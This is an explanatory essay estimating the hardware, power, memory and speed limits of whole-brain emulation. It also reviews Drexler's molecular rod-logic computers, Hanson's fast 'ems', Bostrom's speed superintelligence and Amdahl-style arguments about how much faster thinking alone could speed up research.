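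The network's delay sets a rough limit on the speed-up. One hop between LineShine's computers takes 1.07 microseconds, and a message in the fastest layout that Feng and colleagues tested may need three hops. If the chips have to exchange spikes every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, the emulation can run at most about 30 times human speed. If careful placement of neurons raised the shortest signal delay between chips to one millisecond of brain time, the limit would be about 300 times. Adding processors would therefore not bring a cluster of this kind to 1,000 times human speed.

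### More processors, or faster memory

Below that limit, adding processors makes the emulation faster. With 200,000 H100s, each chip would handle a tenth as many neurons and synapses. The arithmetic for each step would then take about 1.1 microseconds, and the limit from memory traffic would rise to between 6 and 17 times real time. The cluster would cost ten times as much per hour, but an hour of the emulation's experience would cost the same as before. The ceiling of five therefore applies to a particular number of chips, as the author acknowledges.

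The gains last only while communication between computers keeps up with computation. When Feng and colleagues quadrupled the number of computers running their whole-brain model, it ran 3.8 times faster. A model half that size ran only 5.7 times faster on eight times as many computers, because the processors no longer had enough computation to fill the time spent waiting for messages. An emulation running faster than real time would have even less time to overlap communication with computation.

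Other simulators have the same difficulty. *Continuous benchmarking* (2026) reports that after NEST's developers sped up spike delivery within each computer, communication between computers became the greater obstacle on large machines.

The network would also have to carry a lot of data. In a workshop talk, Michael Andregg argued that estimates for brain emulation often overlook communication, and he priced networking equipment at $10 per gigabit per second (Andregg (2023), in *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?*). If neurons were placed at random on 20,000 chips, each spike would have to reach nearly 2,000 of those chips. At four bytes per message and one spike per neuron per second, every chip would receive about 260 gigabits per second, and the network would cost about $52 million. Running the emulation five times faster would multiply both figures by five, unless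 better placement reduced the traffic.

Chips that keep their memory beside the arithmetic circuits, like those used in the record simulation of cortex, would remove most of the limit on memory traffic. But they hold much less data, so storing 2 petabytes would take about 45,000 of Cerebras's wafer-sized processors, which would draw roughly a gigawatt. The emulation would run faster, with communication between wafers now limiting its speed, but it would need a much larger building.

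### Size and power

The table gives estimates of the space and power each cluster would need. The estimates are based on eight H100s in a 10-kilowatt server, four servers in a rack, 1.6 cubic metres per rack, three square metres of floor per rack including aisles, and 20% extra power for cooling. The newer GPUs are installed 72 to a 140-kilowatt rack.

| Processors | Racks | Floor area | Volume of racks | Power |
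|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 310 | 940 m² | 500 m³ | 15 megawatts |
| 20,000 H100s | 630 | 1,900 m² | 1,000 m³ | 30 megawatts |
| 40,000 H100s | 1,250 | 3,800 m² | 2,000 m³ | 60 megawatts |
| 7,000 newer GPUs | 100 | 300 m² | 160 m³ | 16 megawatts |

Running one emulation in real time, the cluster of 20,000 H100s would take up about 770,000 times the brain's 1.3 litres and draw 1.5 million times its 20 watts. If the cluster could reach five times real time, it would use 300,000 times as much energy as the brain per hour of experience. A cluster of the newer GPUs would take up about 120,000 times the brain's volume but would still draw about 800,000 times its power.

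Very little of the volume is silicon. The 20,000 processor dies, stacked without gaps, would fill about 13 litres, not counting the memory chips beside them. The rest is mostly air, metal, cooling equipment and power supplies. Better packaging could therefore make the machine much smaller without a new kind of transistor, but it would reduce power use much less.

### Compressing the emulation

A program that needs less computation than the emulation might be able to do the same thinking. Engineers already train small neural networks to imitate large ones, a method called distillation, and an artificial network could similarly be trained on an emulation's activity or behaviour. If that network needed only Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and consisted of dense layers, the tensor cores of a single H100 could in principle supply the operations. But the network would also have to fit in the chip's 80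 gigabytes of memory, which is less than one bit for every 250 synapses.

The computation needed for distillation depends on what the new network can learn from. If the brain divides cleanly into regions, engineers could train a separate network to reproduce the spikes leaving each region, and every second of emulation would provide a lot of data. If they could use only speech and movement, they would get far less data per second and would have to run the emulation much longer. Long runs would also raise a moral problem, since they might put an emulated person through years of experience just to produce training data.

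*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests that distillation could probably capture a person's next few seconds of behaviour at a reasonable cost, but describes this as much less certain for months or years of behaviour. Over longer periods, what the person learns changes how they respond. A network could copy every short response well and still form memories or change its beliefs in the wrong way. Small errors can also build up, because each response affects the situations that follow. A network trained only on outputs would be a simulation in the narrow sense, and could fail in the same way as a language model trained on a diary.

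Present tests cover far too short a time to settle this. Zanichelli and colleagues describe ZAPBench, one of the field's most advanced benchmarks, in which models predict 30 seconds of activity in a zebrafish larva's brain. A month is about 86,000 times longer. A test also couldn't simply require the compressed mind to match the original moment by moment, because two runs of the full emulation would themselves drift apart if their inputs differed slightly. A fairer test would be to run the full emulation several times and check whether the compressed version differs from those runs in memory, skills and character by more than they differ from one another. At $40,000 an hour, running the full emulation in real time for one subjective year would cost about $350 million, and the test would need several such runs.

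## Paper designs for far denser computers

The claim that a human-equivalent mind could fit in a cubic centimetre or less rests mainly on designs for mechanical computers with parts a few atoms wide. Drexler analysed such machines in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), which he expanded into a textbook, *Nanosystems* (1992). The textbook is far more detailed than *Engines of Creation* and works through friction, thermal vibration, error rates and cooling for parts that nobody has yet been able to make.

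### Sliding rods

Freitas (1999) explains Drexler's design, known as rod logic, in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*. Rods about one nanometre wide slide inside a solid housing and cross each other at right angles. Each rod has knobs, and the position of one rod determines whether its knob blocks the rod it crosses.

Suppose a rod stands for 1 if it has moved and 0 if it hasn't. A clock mechanism sets the input rods, pulls on the output rod, and then returns the rods to their starting positions for the next inputs. If each input blocks the output when its value is 1, the output can move only when every input is 0. This is the logical function NOR, and NOR gates alone are enough to build every other logical function.

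Freitas gives these figures for Drexler's benchmark processor:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Volume of a gate | 16 cubic nanometres |
| Volume of a register, which stores one bit | 40 cubic nanometres |
| Switching time | 0.1 nanoseconds |
| Energy per gate per cycle | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ joules |
| Gates | 1 million |
| Registers | 10,000 |
| Width of the processor | 400 nanometres |
| Speed | 10⁹ instructions per second |
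| Power | 60 nanowatts |

Each gate uses about 1/220 of the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. This doesn't violate the limit because a gate that returns its rods to their starting positions erases nothing, so it loses energy only to friction and vibration. The registers do erase bits. If all 10,000 erase one bit per cycle at the Landauer limit, they give off 29 nanowatts of heat, about half the processor's total.

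These figures are calculated, and the estimates have changed a lot. Merkle (1989), in *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10⁻²⁴ joules*, estimated that rod logic would use about 10⁻²¹ joules per gate operation, nearly 80 times the later figure. He compared it with a proposed superconducting switch that would use a thousandth as much energy at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Cooling the switch with a refrigerator that uses a thousand joules to remove each joule of heat would cancel that advantage.

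Freitas expects electronic devices to switch 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than rod logic of the same size, because electrons are thousands of times lighter than atomic nuclei. But heat would be a much worse problem for electronics. Freitas calculates that molecular electronics with one gate per cubic nanometre, running at 10 gigahertz and moving single electrons at one volt, would give off a watt per cubic micrometre. That is a million times the power density of rod logic.

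### Turning joints

Ralph Merkle and colleagues later proposed a simpler mechanical computer in *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (2018). Earlier designs needed many kinds of parts, such as gears, springs, clutches and sliding plates. Memory was the main difficulty, because it requires parts to connect and disconnect at the right moments. The new design does this using only stiff bars and pivots.

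The design's two building blocks are locks and balances. A lock has two inputs, and moving either one prevents the other from moving. A balance is a bar with a pivot in the middle, and it passes a push to whichever end is free. Together, locks and balances can do everything a general-purpose computer needs.

The energy estimate depends on the friction in a pivot. In a 2017 molecular-dynamics study, Tad Hogg and colleagues simulated a joint that turns on single carbon atoms' bonds inside a diamond-like housing, and found a drag coefficient γ of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ kg m²/s. Turning such a joint steadily through an angle θ in a time t loses

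E = γθ²/t.

A joint that turns one radian in 5 nanoseconds, half a cycle at 100 megahertz, would lose 4 × 10⁻²⁷ joules. A gate with ten such joints would lose 4 × 10⁻²⁶ joules, about 1/70,000 of the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. Only a program that avoids erasing information would get the full benefit.

The simulation tested only one joint, so it can't show how much more energy a working computer would lose in bending bars, vibrations and the mechanism that drives the clock. Merkle and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built a working system to this design at any scale, though they suggest its simplicity might suit microfabrication.

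### The sugar cube

Many writers have repeated the figure of 10²¹ instructions per second for a computer the size of a sugar cube. Much of its fame comes from *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), a philosophical paper for which Bostrom needed a cautious estimate of how much computing a future civilisation could do. He credited the design to Drexler and said that the size excluded cooling and power supply. When the futurist George Dvorsky retold the argument in 2009, he kept the figure but left out the exclusion.

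Bostrom's source is *Nanosystems*, whose chapter on computers includes a section on cooling and computational capacity. His figure matches a trillion of the benchmark processors, each running at a billion instructions per second. Heat is a tighter constraint than space, because the processors would occupy about 0.06 cubic centimetres but give off 60 kilowatts, at 60 nanowatts each. Using the efficiency given elsewhere in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt, the total would be 100 kilowatts.

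Drexler planned to remove the heat with coolant flowing through pipes that branch like blood vessels. *Entropy transport (cooling) technologies* lists their capacity as 10 kilowatts per square centimetre, or 60 kilowatts over the six faces of a one-centimetre cube. A cube packed solid with processors would be about 16 times faster but give off nearly a megawatt. Limits on cooling therefore probably explain why the figure is 10²¹ and not 10²².

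Drexler knew that parts which work alone may overheat in bulk. In a passage from the book, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *More energy*, he gives the power density of his molecular motors as more than 10¹⁵ watts per cubic metre and adds that cooling limits would presumably prevent a cubic metre of them from running continuously.

The best measured cooling of a chip stack, 3.9 kilowatts per cubic centimetre, is about a fifteenth of what the sugar cube needs to run at full speed. Full cooling with water that warmed by 60 °C would take a quarter of a litre every second. With only the best measured cooling, the cube could run 6.5 × 10¹⁹ instructions per second, but the equipment outside it would still be much larger than the cube.

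### One fast mind or a million slow ones

If a mind needs 10¹⁵ operations per second and each operation takes one instruction, a computer executing 10²¹ instructions per second could in principle run one mind at a million times human speed or a million minds in real time. The detailed emulation of 2025 needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, so the same computer could run about 70 such emulations in real time or one at about 70 times human speed.

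Neither version of the millionfold speed-up would work in Drexler's cube. At that speed, a millisecond of brain time lasts a nanosecond, in which each processor can carry out one instruction. If updating a neuron takes 50 instructions in a row and the model needs an update every millisecond of brain time, the top speed is 20,000 times human speed. With updates every 0.1 milliseconds, it falls to 2,000 times. Signals in a mechanical computer are also too slow, because they travel at roughly the speed of sound, which Freitas gives as about 10 kilometres per second for diamond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to cross the brain, it would have to cross the cube in 10 nanoseconds at a millionfold speed-up, but it would take a microsecond, a hundred times too long. Electrical or optical links could carry the long-distance signals, but they would not make the processors faster.

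A computer the size of a sugar cube would not have enough memory to run a million minds in real time. *Re: Volume of Human-Equivalent Intelligence*, a 1999 mailing-list exchange, quotes Drexler's estimate that random-access memory could store 20 megabytes per cubic micrometre. At 3 petabytes each, a million minds would need 150 cubic centimetres of memory. With space set aside for processors, the cube would hold about 6,000 minds and could run each at about 160 times human speed. This would use both the memory and the processors fully, but it leaves no room for coolant pipes.

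One participant in the mailing-list exchange calculated that the computers needed for one mind would fit in a much smaller volume, about 98,000 cubic micrometres, or a cube 46 micrometres wide. At the same density, a cube that size would hold only 2 terabytes, about 1,500 times less than the 3 petabytes assumed here. Someone replied by asking whether the estimate had allowed for cooling.

### How small 3 petabytes could be

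Processors would take up very little space in a machine built to run one mind. A million of Drexler's processors, enough for 10¹⁵ instructions per second, would fit in a cube 40 micrometres wide and draw 60 milliwatts. The memory would take up over a thousand times as much space.

| Storage | Bits per cubic micrometre | Volume of 3 petabytes | Width as a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked memory for AI chips, 36 gigabytes per stack | 3 | 7 litres | 19 cm |
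| Flash memory card, 2 terabytes | 100 | 0.25 litres | 6 cm |
| Drexler's register rods | 10⁷ | 2.4 mm³ | 1.3 mm |
| Drexler's random-access memory | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 0.15 mm³ | 0.5 mm |
| Diamond with 1,000 atoms per bit | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 0.14 mm³ | 0.5 mm |
| DNA | 10⁹ | 0.02 mm³ | 0.3 mm |

Flash memory could already hold the data for a mind in a fifth of the brain's volume, but it is far too slow to run one. Its cells also wear out after a limited number of writes, and an emulation that learns has to keep changing its synapses. The faster memory used beside AI chips would need more than five times the brain's volume to hold the same data.

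DNA is the densest material in the table and the only one of the last four that exists. It suits archives, since reading it means copying and sequencing molecules, which usually takes hours. A paused emulation could in principle fit in a grain of DNA smaller than a pinhead, but a running one needs memory that its processors can reach within nanoseconds. The wires, switches or rods that provide this access take up space, and the figure for diamond with 1,000 atoms per bit includes them only if 1,000 atoms are enough for both the bit and its share of the access machinery.

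### The dispute over building them

Drexler's calculations assume a factory that can place reactive molecules exactly where they are wanted. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, the chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering carbon-60, argued that no such machine could work. He pictured a robot arm that picks up atoms one by one. To control a reaction, the arm would also have to hold all the atoms around the reaction site. He argued that this would take more fingers than could fit, because the fingers are made of atoms too, and that the fingers would stick to whatever they held.

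Drexler and several colleagues replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In his designs, a mechanical arm or conveyor presses one reactive molecule against another, and the two react through ordinary chemistry. They pointed to the ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, as proof that molecular machines can build complex products without fingers.

The exchange continued in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could carry out precise reactions, but said enzymes need water, which would rule out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make. He added that pushing two molecules together doesn't ensure that they react as intended, because the surrounding atoms also have to move in the right way. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water or enzymes, and that holding the molecules in place would prevent many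 unwanted reactions.

Smalley's first argument doesn't apply to the designs in *Nanosystems*, because they don't use fingers. His later argument is harder to dismiss, because the ribosome builds soft chains in water and rod logic needs stiff, diamond-like parts, but it doesn't show that those parts are impossible to make. Building a computer out of rods requires only a small set of reliable reactions, while Smalley was mostly arguing against a machine that could build almost anything, including copies of itself. Neither Smalley nor Drexler had an experiment that settled the matter.

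The US National Research Council considered the question in its 2006 review of the federal nanotechnology programme. It concluded that researchers could calculate the theoretical performance of such manufacturing systems but could not reliably predict the speeds, error rates and efficiencies the systems would eventually achieve. It recommended funding experiments that could connect the theory to working devices. Its conclusion seems to apply to rod logic too.

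Some supporters made similar admissions. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, a proposal from 2003, calls earlier theoretical work on the practical use of such devices "incomplete and fragmentary". MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* was more confident. It argued that models already gave assurance that molecular manufacturing breaks no physical law, and compared it to the relay computer. Engineers had relays long before they built computers from them, because they first needed a good theory of computation. The comparison is weaker than it seems, since rod logic already has a theory but lacks the parts.

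Heat also makes atoms jiggle, which limits how small and soft the parts can be. A part held in place with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres at room temperature, a small fraction of an atom's width. If the parts were softer or the tolerances tighter than expected, a designer could make the rods thicker and run them more slowly. The machine would probably work eventually, but it might no longer be better than electronics.

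### What people have made atom by atom

In *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) proposed first designing proteins that form simple molecular machines, which would then help to build more capable ones. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design, and his laboratory has made proteins that assemble into rings around axles. These parts turn at random as surrounding molecules strike them, and nobody has used them to build the stiff machinery that Drexler planned as a later step.

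Physicists have taken a more direct route, using microscopes whose tips can move single atoms. Freitas describes a 1996 IBM experiment in which a tip pushed carbon-60 molecules along steps in a copper surface, like beads on an abacus. That year, another group made a mechanical latch about 50 nanometres across and switched it with a microscope tip. Its action resembled that of one of Drexler's gates, though its parts were not atomically precise.

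In 2016, a group at Delft University of Technology built a rewritable memory of about one kilobyte by moving chlorine atoms on copper. It worked at −196 °C, and reading 64 bits took about a minute. At that rate, one instrument would need about 700 million years to read 3 petabytes. Two years later, researchers at the University of Alberta made an electronic OR gate by removing individual hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface.

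These results show that people can make individual bits and gates with atomic precision. Researchers made them on flat surfaces, a few at a time, and mostly in vacuum chambers the size of a desk. As of late 2026, nobody has reported a working rod-logic gate, and one benchmark processor would need a million such gates.

### Stacked chips and recycled charge

Chipmakers are already making computers denser by stacking components. Flash memory chips now have more than 300 layers of cells, and the memory beside AI processors comes in stacks of 12 or more chips. Some processors have an extra layer of fast memory, which shortens the distance data has to travel.

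Stacking could make the hardware for a whole emulation much smaller. The middle estimate for one emulation is 20,000 H100 processors, which contain about 13 litres of silicon. If the chips were ground down to 50 micrometres thick and stacked, they would fill only 0.8 litres. But at 700 watts each they would draw 14 megawatts, and the stack would have to be at least 3.6 litres for the best measured cooling between layers to remove that much heat. Adding 3 petabytes of today's stacked memory brings the total to about 11 litres, or eight times the brain's volume, not counting pipes and wiring. At a typical 0.8 volts, the stack would also need a current of more than 17 million amperes, and nobody has designed a way to deliver it.

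Lower power would help with both problems. Conventional chips throw away the energy stored in a wire or transistor each time its voltage drops. Vaire Computing, a start-up based in Britain and the United States, is developing chips that return much of that energy to a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth. In 2025, the company tested its first chip, Ice River, and reported that recovering energy reduced its test circuits' total energy use, though by less than half.

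Vaire has spoken of eventually improving efficiency 4,000-fold. That would cut the energy per operation from today's 10⁻¹² joules to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, still about nine times the Landauer limit for an operation that erases 10,000 bits. To get there, the company would have to waste far less energy moving charge. Changing voltages more gradually reduces that waste, but it would probably make the chips slower, so a designer would need more of them.

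Hanson assumes that ems will run on reversible hardware that uses much less energy than a brain at the same speed. Vaire's goal of a 4,000-fold improvement would fall short of that. It would cut the 20,000-processor cluster's power from 30 megawatts to 7.5 kilowatts, which is still 375 times the brain's 20 watts.

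## Scenarios of fast minds and what speed would buy them

Hanson's *The Age of Em* assumes that cheap human emulations ("ems") exist and works out what kind of society they would form. Most ems in the book think about 1,000 times faster than people and earn little more than the rent on their hardware. Because the book assumes such minds, it can't show that they are possible. Given that assumption, some of its conclusions follow from physics, while others depend on what speed would cost.

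According to *Book Review: Age of Em*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without that condition. The reviewer liked the book but found its level of detail strange, citing two pages on future swear words. In a harsher Econlib review (2016), the reviewer accepts emulation for the sake of argument but still finds the reasoning not very rigorous.

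The figure of 1,000 fits two of Hanson's other results. First, Hanson expects the em economy to double every few weeks. An em working at human speed would live through about 700 doublings in a forty-year career, so its job would change many times before it retired. At 1,000 times human speed, the same career takes two weeks and fits within one doubling. This result depends heavily on the growth estimate. If the economy doubled once a year, 40 times human speed would be enough. Second, ems much faster than 1,000 times human speed would notice delays when talking across a city.

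### Meeting distances

Two ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality if signals travel between them and back within their reaction time. Hanson's figures imply a human reaction time of 0.1 seconds. At a speed-up factor of S, the greatest comfortable distance is therefore

d = c × 0.1 seconds / 2S,

where c is the speed of light. At 1,000 times human speed, the reaction time is 0.1 milliseconds. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, enough to reach someone 15 kilometres away and return. At one million times, the distance shrinks to 15 metres. Light in optical fibre travels at about 70% of its full speed, according to Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, which reduces both distances by nearly a third.

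| | 1,000 times human speed | One million times |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.1 microseconds |
| Meeting distance at light speed | 15 km | 15 m |
| Meeting distance through fibre | 10.5 km | 10.5 m |
| Height of a body that moves naturally | 1.7 mm | 1.7 micrometres |
| Wait for a fibre signal to cross half the globe and return | 3 subjective minutes | 2 subjective days |
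| Wait while a person pauses for two seconds | 33 subjective minutes | 23 subjective days |

A city of kilo-ems would need much better hardware than today's. On present chips, the detailed emulation of 2025 would fill a square 550 metres wide at this speed. About 600 such emulations would fit in a circle 15 kilometres across, and they would use more than twice the world's electricity. At a million times human speed, heat would be a serious problem even with brain-like efficiency, because a hundred colleagues within 15 metres of each other would give off two gigawatts.

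### Bodies for fast minds

A fast mind in a human-sized body would find its limbs hopelessly slow. Smaller bodies can move faster because their natural vibrations are quicker. The lowest frequency at which a free bar vibrates along its length is

f = v/2L,

where L is its length and v is the speed of sound in the material. Making the bar 1,000 times shorter makes each vibration 1,000 times quicker. Bending vibrations follow the same rule if the bar's thickness shrinks too. A 1.7-metre body would therefore have to shrink to 1.7 millimetres to keep up with a kilo-em.

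Gravity would feel a thousand times weaker to such an em. Falling its own height would take 0.019 seconds, or 19 seconds of its subjective time, compared with 0.6 seconds for a person. It would also see less light because, as Sandberg points out, a faster sensor collects less in each sampling interval. Even with a full-sized eye, a kilo-em would see direct sunlight as a person sees a dim room, and a tiny eye would collect far less.

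The brain wouldn't fit in this body. A skull shrunk in proportion has a volume of about 0.0013 cubic millimetres, while Drexler's densest random-access memory would need 0.15 cubic millimetres to store 3 petabytes. A body for a mind running a million times faster than a human's would be the size of a bacterium, with fewer atoms in its skull than the mind has bits. In both cases, the brain would have to operate the body from a distance. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) discusses this arrangement, which works only if the two are close enough to avoid noticeable delays.

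*Lillipution Uploads* (Hanson 1992) had earlier calculated how small a body could be with the brain inside. It fills half the skull with memory and half with processors, both based on Drexler's designs. At 40 cubic nanometres per bit, 10¹⁵ bits take up 0.04 cubic millimetres, so the skull needs a volume of 0.08 cubic millimetres, about 19 million times smaller than a human skull. The body would be shorter by the cube root of that, 266 times, which makes it about 7 millimetres tall, and it would move 266 times faster. In the 1994 version of the paper, the body uses 16 watts. Its skin would have to shed about 60 watts per square centimetre, over half of what a fan and heat sink can remove, so Hanson suggested that such ems might live underwater.

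This design does not work under larger estimates of the brain's memory and computation. With 3 petabytes of memory, the same calculation gives a body two centimetres tall that moves about 90 times faster than a person's. If the mind also needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, and each takes one instruction, the processors in its skull could run it only slightly faster than real time, which is far too slow for that body.

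### Does twice the speed cost twice as much?

Hanson assumes that an em's running cost is proportional to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. In Gizmodo's example, an em running at a million times human speed would cost a billion times as much as one running at a thousandth of human speed. In an Overcoming Bias post, Hanson suggests that costs rise faster than speed beyond about a million times human speed and become infinite at some maximum speed, perhaps a billion times human speed.

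The assumption works because electronic circuits are much faster than neurons, so at human speed one circuit can update many simulated neurons in turn. To double the speed, a designer can use twice as many circuits and give each one half as many neurons.

One objection is that faster processors use more energy per operation. A higher clock rate usually requires a higher voltage, and the energy per operation grows with the square of the voltage. If voltage rises in proportion to the clock rate, doubling the clock rate quadruples the energy per operation. Hanson's approach avoids this by adding processors instead of speeding them up.

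However, more processors also have to exchange more data, so speed grows more slowly than the number of processors. In the large LineShine runs described earlier, eight times as many computers made one brain model only 5.7 times faster, so each simulated second used 40% more total computer time. If that trend continued, a thousandfold speed-up would take about 3,800 times as many computers. Delays in sending data between computers would probably stop an ordinary cluster from getting any faster long before that point.

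Reversible hardware might seem to make the problem worse, because doubling a reversible device's speed quadruples its power. But this matters only if each device has to run faster. Suppose every device performs f operations per second. The rental cost per operation is a/f, because a faster device does more work for the same rent, while the energy cost per operation is bf. The total,

a/f + bf,

is lowest when the two parts are equal. This agrees with Hanson's expectation that ems would spend about as much on renting hardware as on energy and cooling. The best value of f doesn't depend on how fast the em thinks, so a faster em can use more devices at the same f and pay in proportion.

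This stops working once every neuron and synapse has its own circuit, because there is no more work to divide. After that, only faster circuits can speed up the mind. At the H100's clock rate, the limit is about 3,500 times human speed, as calculated earlier. A thousandfold speed-up is below that limit, so its cost could plausibly be proportional to speed if purpose-built hardware solves the communication problem. At a million times human speed, proportional cost also requires much faster circuits that use no more energy per operation.

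The assumption fails sooner for slow ems. A mind running at a thousandth of human speed still has to store all its synapses. On present chips, memory determines how many processors one emulation needs, so running the emulation more slowly would save electricity but not processors. Hanson accepts that the cost of very slow ems would not fall in proportion to their speed. Moving most of their memory to cheaper, slower storage could save money.

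### Why anyone would pay for speed

If the hourly cost of running a mind is proportional to its speed, a given amount of thinking costs the same at any speed. A year of subjective work takes a year of calendar time on one set of hardware, or about nine hours on a thousand times as much hardware. An owner who can rent out the hardware afterwards gets the result earlier for the same price.

A million ems at human speed would also cost the same as one em a million times faster. The single fast mind is better for work whose steps depend on each other. *Superintelligence 5*, a post from a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, adds that groups lose time to communication, though they can draw on more varied knowledge. Hanson suggested in his 1992 post that a million slower minds would often be worth more than a single very fast one.

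Hanson's Overcoming Bias post gives several other reasons to want speed. A fast em could win a race between projects or outthink an opponent in a negotiation. One very fast manager could do the jobs of a thousand managers without meetings to coordinate them. Ems could also sleep and take their leisure at high speed, so they would rarely be away from work.

In financial trading, a small lead in speed can be worth a lot. Sandberg cites claims that a one-millisecond advantage is worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more, though much of that value comes from getting ahead of competitors in the queue. In other tasks, speed matters only up to a threshold. Airbag electronics must determine whether to inflate the bag within 15 to 30 milliseconds of a crash. They could do this in the early 1970s, and faster computers have since mainly made the decision more sophisticated.

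### Bostrom's speed superintelligence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines "speed superintelligence" as a system that can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. The book distinguishes it from collective superintelligence, which combines many smaller minds, and quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice.

*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his simplest example, an emulation on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. The arithmetic is right. At the lower speed, a typical book that takes a person about six hours to read would take two seconds, and a four-hour afternoon would be equivalent to more than four and a half years. At the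 higher speed, an eight-hour day would be equivalent to about 900 years.

Bostrom also imagines the emulation watching a friend drop a teacup, which seems to fall for several hours. This is an exaggeration, since a one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, which would seem like 75 minutes to a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human's.

The thesis is a more important example, because the calculation covers only the time spent thinking. A thesis in mathematics might take an afternoon, but for one in biology the emulation might have to raise mice, and for one in history it might have to wait for an archive to open. Bostrom recognizes that the outside world would seem very slow to a fast mind, and suggests that it might cope by having a tiny body or living in virtual reality.

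### A society in fast forward

A fast mind could avoid some of this waiting if its whole world ran faster too. In *The Temporal Singularity*, Spigler (2018) proposes simulating a society of artificial minds faster than real time. Its members would work on science and technology, including the computers that run the simulation. If their inventions made the simulation faster, they could make the next inventions sooner. Thousands or even millions of years of their history might then pass in a short time outside.

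Spigler estimates that a minimal version would need 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. He multiplies three numbers:

number of minds × speed-up factor × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per mind.

For example, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would run 100 minds in real time or 10 minds at ten times real time. Supercomputers have since reached the lower figure. The estimate assumes that artificial minds with general intelligence already exist, that the computation required grows linearly with the number of minds and their speed, and that simulating their surroundings takes almost no computation.

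The requirement would be much larger for emulations. A hundred detailed emulations of the 2025 type would need 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s to run in real time, and El Capitan has enough memory for only one or perhaps two. Spigler expects more efficient artificial minds to need less, but he gives no memory budget for them.

The assumption about surroundings is weaker still. Spigler points out that learning programs can play Atari games at thousands of frames per second on an ordinary computer, while people play at no more than 60. But a video game takes little computing power to simulate because its programmers wrote all its rules. A society looking for new drugs would need simulated molecules that behave like real ones. Atom-by-atom simulations run far slower than real molecules move, so the society's scientists would often get an answer sooner from a real laboratory.

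Spigler acknowledges this problem and suggests alternating fast work inside the simulation with experiments outside it. He also accepts that manufacturing could limit how fast the society speeds up. Suppose each new generation of computers takes a year to build and runs the society twice as fast as the last. After ten years the society would run about 1,000 times faster, but this is still steady exponential growth. To speed up without limit in a finite time, the society would also have to keep shortening the construction time. If that time halved with each generation, infinitely many generations would fit into two years, though physical limits would stop the process first.

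### Waiting for the world

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl observed in 1967 that adding processors can't shorten the part of a program that has to run in sequence. The same reasoning applies to a project that combines thinking with waiting. If waiting takes up a fraction w of the original time, and the thinking becomes S times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/S).

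| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | One million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

Suppose a ten-year project includes one year of waiting for experiments. A kilo-em could do the nine years of thinking in a little over three days, but the project would still take just over a year. A mind a million times faster than a human would finish only about three days earlier. If 10% of a project consists of waiting, no increase in thinking speed can make the project more than ten times faster.

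A fast mind would often have to wait for other people. Sandberg notes that the slowest participant sets the pace of a conversation. If a kilo-em needs a decision from someone who has just gone to bed for eight hours, it waits 11 subjective months. It can slow down or pause to avoid the boredom, but it won't get the decision any sooner. Early ems would face this constantly. Hanson argues in his 1994 essay that most of their colleagues would be ordinary people at first, and most of the machinery they managed would be built for human speeds, so very fast hardware might not be worth its price.

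Hanson also doubts that fast thinking alone would do much for economic growth. In his scenario, the economy grows quickly mainly because factories can produce new workers as fast as they produce other equipment.

### Kelly's "thinkism" and the reply

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008) that expecting a superhuman AI to solve the world's technical problems almost as soon as it appears confuses intelligence with work. Nobody can discover how cells age just by reading the literature and thinking, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Getting the data takes days, months or years of experiments on living things. Even much cleverer physicists would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run quickly, but someone has to check them against real cells, which don't speed up.

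Kelly accepts that AI would make science faster but argues that results would not be instant. Amdahl's law supports his argument wherever experiments take up a substantial share of research time.

*Think Twice* (2013) replies that people often fail to use the evidence they already have. The ancient Greeks and Romans had the materials for hot-air balloons but apparently never made one. Lenses existed for more than two thousand years before anyone built a microscope. Half of the people in one study recognised Napoleon from a picture of only six by seven pixels, which suggests that a well-adapted mind can learn a lot from very little data.

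The historical examples are good evidence that some discoveries could be made as soon as someone thinks of them. They don't show how many there are, or whether the important problems in biology are among them. The Napoleon example is weaker because the viewers were matching the picture to a memory of him, whereas a scientist has to find something nobody knows.

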